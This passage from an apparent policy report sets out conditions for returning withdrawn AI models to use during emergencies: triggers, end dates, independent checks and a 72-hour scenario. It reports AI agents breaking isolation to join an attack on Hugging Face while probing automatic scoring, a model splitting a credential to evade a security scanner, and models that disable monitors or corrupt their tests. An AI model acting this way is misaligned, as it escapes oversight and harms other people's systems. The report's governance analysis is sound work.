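Cloud companies are only partly ready to restrict or withdraw models. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls on models in use, found that four vendors had only partly documented how to slow access, suspend a customer, retire a model version and shut down a whole platform in a catastrophe. Google had specific terms for revoking access to certain models, including Mythos and Fable, but the procedures described for Amazon and OpenAI were mainly for planned retirements with advance notice.

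Stopping a model can also cause harm. *ARC-2* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a proposal for governing robots, points out that withdrawing permission from a robot while it is lifting a patient could injure the patient. Stopping an AI agent halfway through changing a hospital's firewall presents a similar problem. The rehearsal should therefore include handing unfinished work to a person.

### Deciding in advance what would end the return

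The antibody pair's 5% limit is the clearest precedent for this condition. A fixed limit helps because people find reasons to continue once work has started. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, an article about the company's technical report, a monitoring tool flagged the agents' activity on June 27, but the run was allowed to continue. OpenAI took the compromised service offline only when it failed on July 4. A rule requiring the company to stop the run after such an alert would have ended it a week earlier.

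Company policies are often vague on this point. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 25% for its policy on pausing when safeguards fall short. The developer had promised to pause "when necessary" and to remove a model from the market as a last resort, but did not specify what would trigger either step.

In one of O'Brien and colleagues' invented scenarios, the service shuts down for most customers when users mark more than 3% of answers as unsatisfactory. The head of the security team then shuts it down completely while the chief executive is asleep, because the company's plan gives the team that authority. The scenario also shows a danger in making exceptions, since essential customers keep their access after the first shutdown and about 15% of their requests continue to go wrong.

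An AI model's misbehavior is harder to measure than a variant's share of cases, so a single percentage threshold would rarely be enough. One confirmed attack on an outside system should end the return immediately. A rise in minor alerts could instead require a review within a day, because staff learn to ignore a trigger that goes off too easily.

### Setting an end date and naming a decision-maker

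Permission to use a restored model needs a fixed end date so that it doesn't outlast the reasons for granting it. Emergency authorizations for Covid-19 antibodies stayed in force long after the treatments had stopped working. The developer has to switch off access on the end date, and customers need to know that date from the start so that they can prepare another way to do the work.

Evidence about an AI model also goes out of date faster than evidence about a drug, partly because developers keep improving their products. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examined Google DeepMind's argument that its models lacked the ability to scheme against their developers. The reviewers wanted a justification for how long the argument would remain valid, noting that a developer will be working to add many of the abilities that could undermine it. They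 also asked the developer to state in advance what behavior would invalidate the argument.

The end date should apply to the permission, not the withdrawal, so that the model shuts down or stays off if officials do nothing. After several renewals without serious problems, the agency could remove the restrictions in steps. The FDA did this with alosetron over 21 years, which would be far too slow for software.

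The case for a named decision-maker comes mainly from aviation. Steve Dickson, who headed the FAA, was publicly responsible for the 737 MAX's return and flew the aircraft himself. AI companies rarely make responsibility this clear. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* combined several developers' published policies into one typical company and found a named role that could expand a model's use, but none responsible for pausing or restricting it. The companies may have such people without disclosing it. Naming one person also exposes them to pressure, which publishing the reasons for a decision can help them resist.

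### Three existing designs and how far anyone has tested them

Eide and Holt's *ARC-2* has the most complete plan for bringing a suspended system back. It has four steps:

1. In shadow mode, the system does its work, but a person confirms every consequential action before it takes effect.
2. In a supervised trial, it performs a fixed set of tasks for a fixed period under full human oversight.
3. Before the system regains its permission, an audit reviews its record, the root cause and the repair.
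4. If the authority had revoked its permission completely, the system must also pass its full certification again.

Any confirmed failure becomes a compulsory part of the new certification tests. Eide and Holt also allow a system's permissions to be reduced automatically but require a human review for every expansion. This is sensible, since officials can usually correct an unnecessary restriction but may not be able to undo the harm from a mistaken return.

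Shadow mode works well when the problem is a model that acts without authorization, because a person can stop the bad action. It does much less against misuse, since the person confirming the action may be the attacker. It also slows the work, although defenders usually have to approve each change to their systems anyway.

Srivastava's R-BED is stronger on evidence. When a failure could have severe or irreversible consequences, the team that made the repair must not be the one that verifies it. The tests' pass marks must be set before anyone sees the results, and a permission must end when the evidence behind it is no longer valid. But R-BED allows the verifiers to work for the same company if they have a separate reporting line. This is too weak for a public model that could cause a disaster, because both teams still depend on the company's revenue.

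*ARC-2* and R-BED both treat missing evidence as a reason for caution. *AI Deployment Authorisation* goes further and turns the decision into a digital certificate that lists any conditions, has an expiry date and can be revoked. The paper scores a system from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment, effects on others, control and auditability. Every score must reach its minimum, so a very useful model still fails if its control score is too low. However, there is no accepted way to score alignment from 0 to 100, so the certificate could look much more precise than the evidence behind it.

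None of the three has been tested in practice. Eide and Holt call the lack of empirical testing the most important gap in their work. *AI Deployment Authorisation* offers a plan for adoption, starting with insurers, but no results. Srivastava works through an invented example of a customer-service agent that handles refunds. Hidden instructions lead it to attempt excessive refunds in 3 of 20 tests. After the company adds a separate check, none of 60 forced attempts succeeds. Even so, the agent returns for only 5% of customer requests over 30 days, because nobody has evidence from real use.

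This example shows that someone can follow the rules from start to finish, but not that the rules lead to better decisions. Srivastava has proposed seven studies, including one on whether independent testers find failures that a company's own team misses, but no one has run any of them. The case for the eight conditions therefore rests mainly on experience with other products and on the AI failures of 2026.

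### What an emergency may change

An emergency can justify shorter and narrower testing. Testers can skip abilities that the approved users won't have access to, and accept a less precise estimate of the failure rate. The agency can also accept good containment while the developer is still looking for the cause of the failure, and publish a short explanation first and a full one later.

An expedited return should still include the independent check, the monitoring and the end date, because they protect people from mistakes that are more likely in a hurry. The independent check can be small, perhaps four outside testers working for a day, but the developer shouldn't replace it with its own assurance. Monitoring makes up for some of the tests nobody had time to run, and the end date forces officials to return to the questions they postponed.

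Access should be narrower when the evidence is weaker. If the agency allowed a general return after one day of testing, it would be using the emergency to justify a risk that most of the new users can't help to reduce. The agency also has to be stricter than usual about need, because need is its reason for accepting less evidence.

Some attacks could do most of their damage before even a one-day check is complete. Standing contracts with testers would help, as would testing repairs while the model is still off. Without either, defenders may have to manage without the model for a few days. That could harm some people, but so could returning the model unchecked, and nobody would have a good basis for comparing the two harms.

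### Should some failures rule out an emergency return?

The best candidate is a model that deliberately undermines its own testing, for example by altering results, hiding an ability or disabling a monitor. Most of the other conditions depend on tests and monitors. In an emergency there are fewer tests, so officials must rely more on each one, and a model that corrupts them can make a bad repair look good.

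This problem has already arisen in practice. During the July tests, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated communicated with one another, and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. *The Law of Stop* quotes an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, which found that the attack seemed mainly aimed at understanding how the automatic scoring worked. OpenAI then closed the main model even to its own researchers (Fortune, 2026). O'Brien and colleagues had warned in 2023 that recovery might be impossible if a model seeks power when it gets access to outside resources.

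The opposing view is that a ban would be too broad and too rigid. Many advanced models sometimes recognize tests or look for ways around restrictions, so a loosely defined ban could also exclude the best substitutes. OpenAI's long-running model once split a login credential into two pieces to get it past a security scanner, and openly explained that it was doing so. A permanent ban would have prevented that model's return after the repair, even though returning it for limited internal use may have been reasonable.

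Defenders can also use some of a model's work without trusting it. If the model reports a software flaw, an engineer can confirm the flaw by reproducing it. A patch is harder to check, because it could contain a hidden weakness that other tools miss. Staff could therefore run an untrusted model on an isolated computer and pass on only the flaws that engineers had confirmed, without restoring defenders' access to the model.

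A model should probably be barred from emergency return if investigators confirm that it deliberately interfered with its tests or monitors, but not if it merely noticed that it was being tested. A barred model could still return by the ordinary route if the independent body later found evidence that didn't depend on the model's cooperation. Investigators may struggle to tell deliberate interference from a clumsy attempt to finish a task, and if they can't tell during an emergency, the model should stay off.

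### A 72-hour emergency

Suppose a developer withdrew a model three weeks ago because of a jailbreak and has a fix that outsiders have not yet tested. Attackers then begin using an unknown flaw in common software to shut down hospitals, and defenders ask to use the model.

**At hour 6**, the agency decides only whether to start the process. Defenders list the tasks they can't do without the model and begin trying substitutes. The developer gives independent testers the old and repaired versions and stops changing the repaired one. Before any results arrive, the agency sets the pass marks and the triggers for a second withdrawal. It also checks whether the model has ever interfered with its own testing. Only the testers get access at this stage.

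**At hour 24**, the agency decides whether a few teams may use the model. By then, testers will have had time to rerun the original jailbreak and try a first set of variants. If a substitute has done the urgent work, the model stays off. Otherwise, perhaps five teams get access for the listed tasks, using computers the agency controls so that a stolen password is not enough to reach the model. Before the teams get access, the developer must have practiced cutting it off.

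Defenders may need looser filters to work with real attack code. In that case, the repaired classifier provides little protection, and safety depends mainly on who can reach the model. Testers should then try to break into the approved accounts and computers instead of looking for new jailbreaks.

**At hour 72**, the agency reviews two days of real use and the results of broader tests. It can withdraw the model, continue with the same teams or admit more named organizations, such as the companies that manage the hospitals' networks. It can't reopen the model to the public, because three days of evidence is too little to justify that. By this point it also publishes its reasons, leaving out details that would help attackers.

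The permission ends automatically on day 14. To renew it, defenders must show that they still need the model, since the flaw may have been patched or the substitutes may have improved. The developer must also complete the tests it skipped. A second renewal should require the ordinary standard of evidence, because repeated emergency renewals could otherwise keep the model in use permanently.

These times are judgments. Two weeks is probably long enough to find and patch one flaw, but short enough that defenders won't have reorganized their work around the model. If the model was withdrawn because it acted without authorization, the first users would also need tested containment and shadow mode. The timetable assumes that testers, contracts and secure computers are ready beforehand. Without them, the decision planned for hour 24 could easily slip to day 4.

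### How the returns of Fable 5 and OpenAI's model score

Neither return was a response to an emergency like this one, and no law required either company to meet these conditions. The scores in the table are based on the public record, so the companies or the government may have done something marked "Not shown" without publishing it.

| Condition | Fable 5 | OpenAI's long-running model |
|---|---|---|
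| Failure explained or contained | Partly met: a classifier blocks the known technique in most cases | Partly met: OpenAI found a contributing cause and added monitoring |
| Independent check on fresh tests | Partly met: government testers examined the new safeguards; whether they used new attacks is not shown | Not shown: OpenAI describes only its own tests |
| Need that no substitute meets | Not shown | Not shown |
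| Narrowest sufficient access | Not met: the public regained access worldwide | Mostly met: limited internal use; number of users not shown |
| Monitoring and rehearsed withdrawal | Partly met: monitoring in place; no rehearsal shown | Partly met: a monitor can pause a session; no rehearsal shown |
| Triggers fixed in advance | Not shown: the draft jailbreak scale sets no level for withdrawal | Partly met for single sessions; not shown for the whole model |
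| End date | Not shown | Not shown |
| Named decision-maker and published reasons | Partly met: Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced approval but no test | Partly met: OpenAI published reasons but named nobody |

Fable 5's low marks on need and access matter less if its evidence met the ordinary standard for a public release. But without a published standard, outsiders can't tell whether it did. Mythos 5 would score better on access, because it went to selected organizations first, but worse on public evidence about the repair.

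OpenAI's narrow access was appropriate for the evidence it had. The bigger concern is that nobody outside the company is known to have checked the repair. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI described the main model in the Hugging Face attack as "trained to be highly persistent", and that only a small number of staff used it for internal research. Both details closely match the long-running model, but they don't prove that it was the same one. If it was, an independent check would have been especially valuable.

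### Would strict conditions cost lives?

Sometimes they would. A patient might die in an attack while the agency is still checking a model that could have stopped it.

The conditions reduce the harm from delay by allowing a small emergency return before a general one. Defenders could have the model within a day, while the public waits for better evidence. Weak conditions can also lead to deaths, as the FDA's experience with hydroxychloroquine suggests, because a rushed product may do harm without helping. After each emergency, the agency should publish an estimate of the harm caused by its delay, as well as any harm caused by the restored model. Otherwise, officials would have a strong reason to be too cautious the next time.

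### Would hard returns tempt developers to hide faults?

Eide and Holt argue for a clear recovery route because operators who expect any suspension to be permanent have a reason to avoid detection instead of fixing the problem.

Slow disclosure is already a problem. Tom's Hardware reported that OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face that OpenAI's models were behind the July attack. The delay left Hugging Face without important information, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI was hiding anything, because investigations take time.

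A developer that reports a fault promptly should get a quick review and be allowed to keep serving essential customers during the repair, where that is safe. One that conceals a fault should lose access to the emergency route. These incentives would help with ordinary faults, but less with a model that undermines its own testing, because a developer that discovered such behavior would know that reporting it could rule out an emergency return. Outside evaluators with direct access to test records would make concealment harder, though they could still miss it.

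### Would rivals fill the gap anyway?

Tom's Hardware reported that the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 led the rankings of accessible models by default during the 18 days in June that export controls kept Fable 5 offline. The US government could ask OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, but it had no similar control over copies of GLM-5.2 that people had already downloaded.

This objection, like the exceptions companies make for competitors, has some merit after a minor jailbreak but little when a model attacks other people's systems on its own. A capable rival model also weakens the case for an emergency return, because defenders can probably use it too.

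In the longer term, strict rules could still lead customers to switch to models with weaker safeguards. Governments can reduce this problem by applying the same conditions to every hosted model sold in their country, including foreign ones. They can't do much about open-weight models, so part of the problem would remain. It would grow if withdrawals became frequent or lasted for months, which is another reason to set out clear tests and steps for returning a model before withdrawing it.
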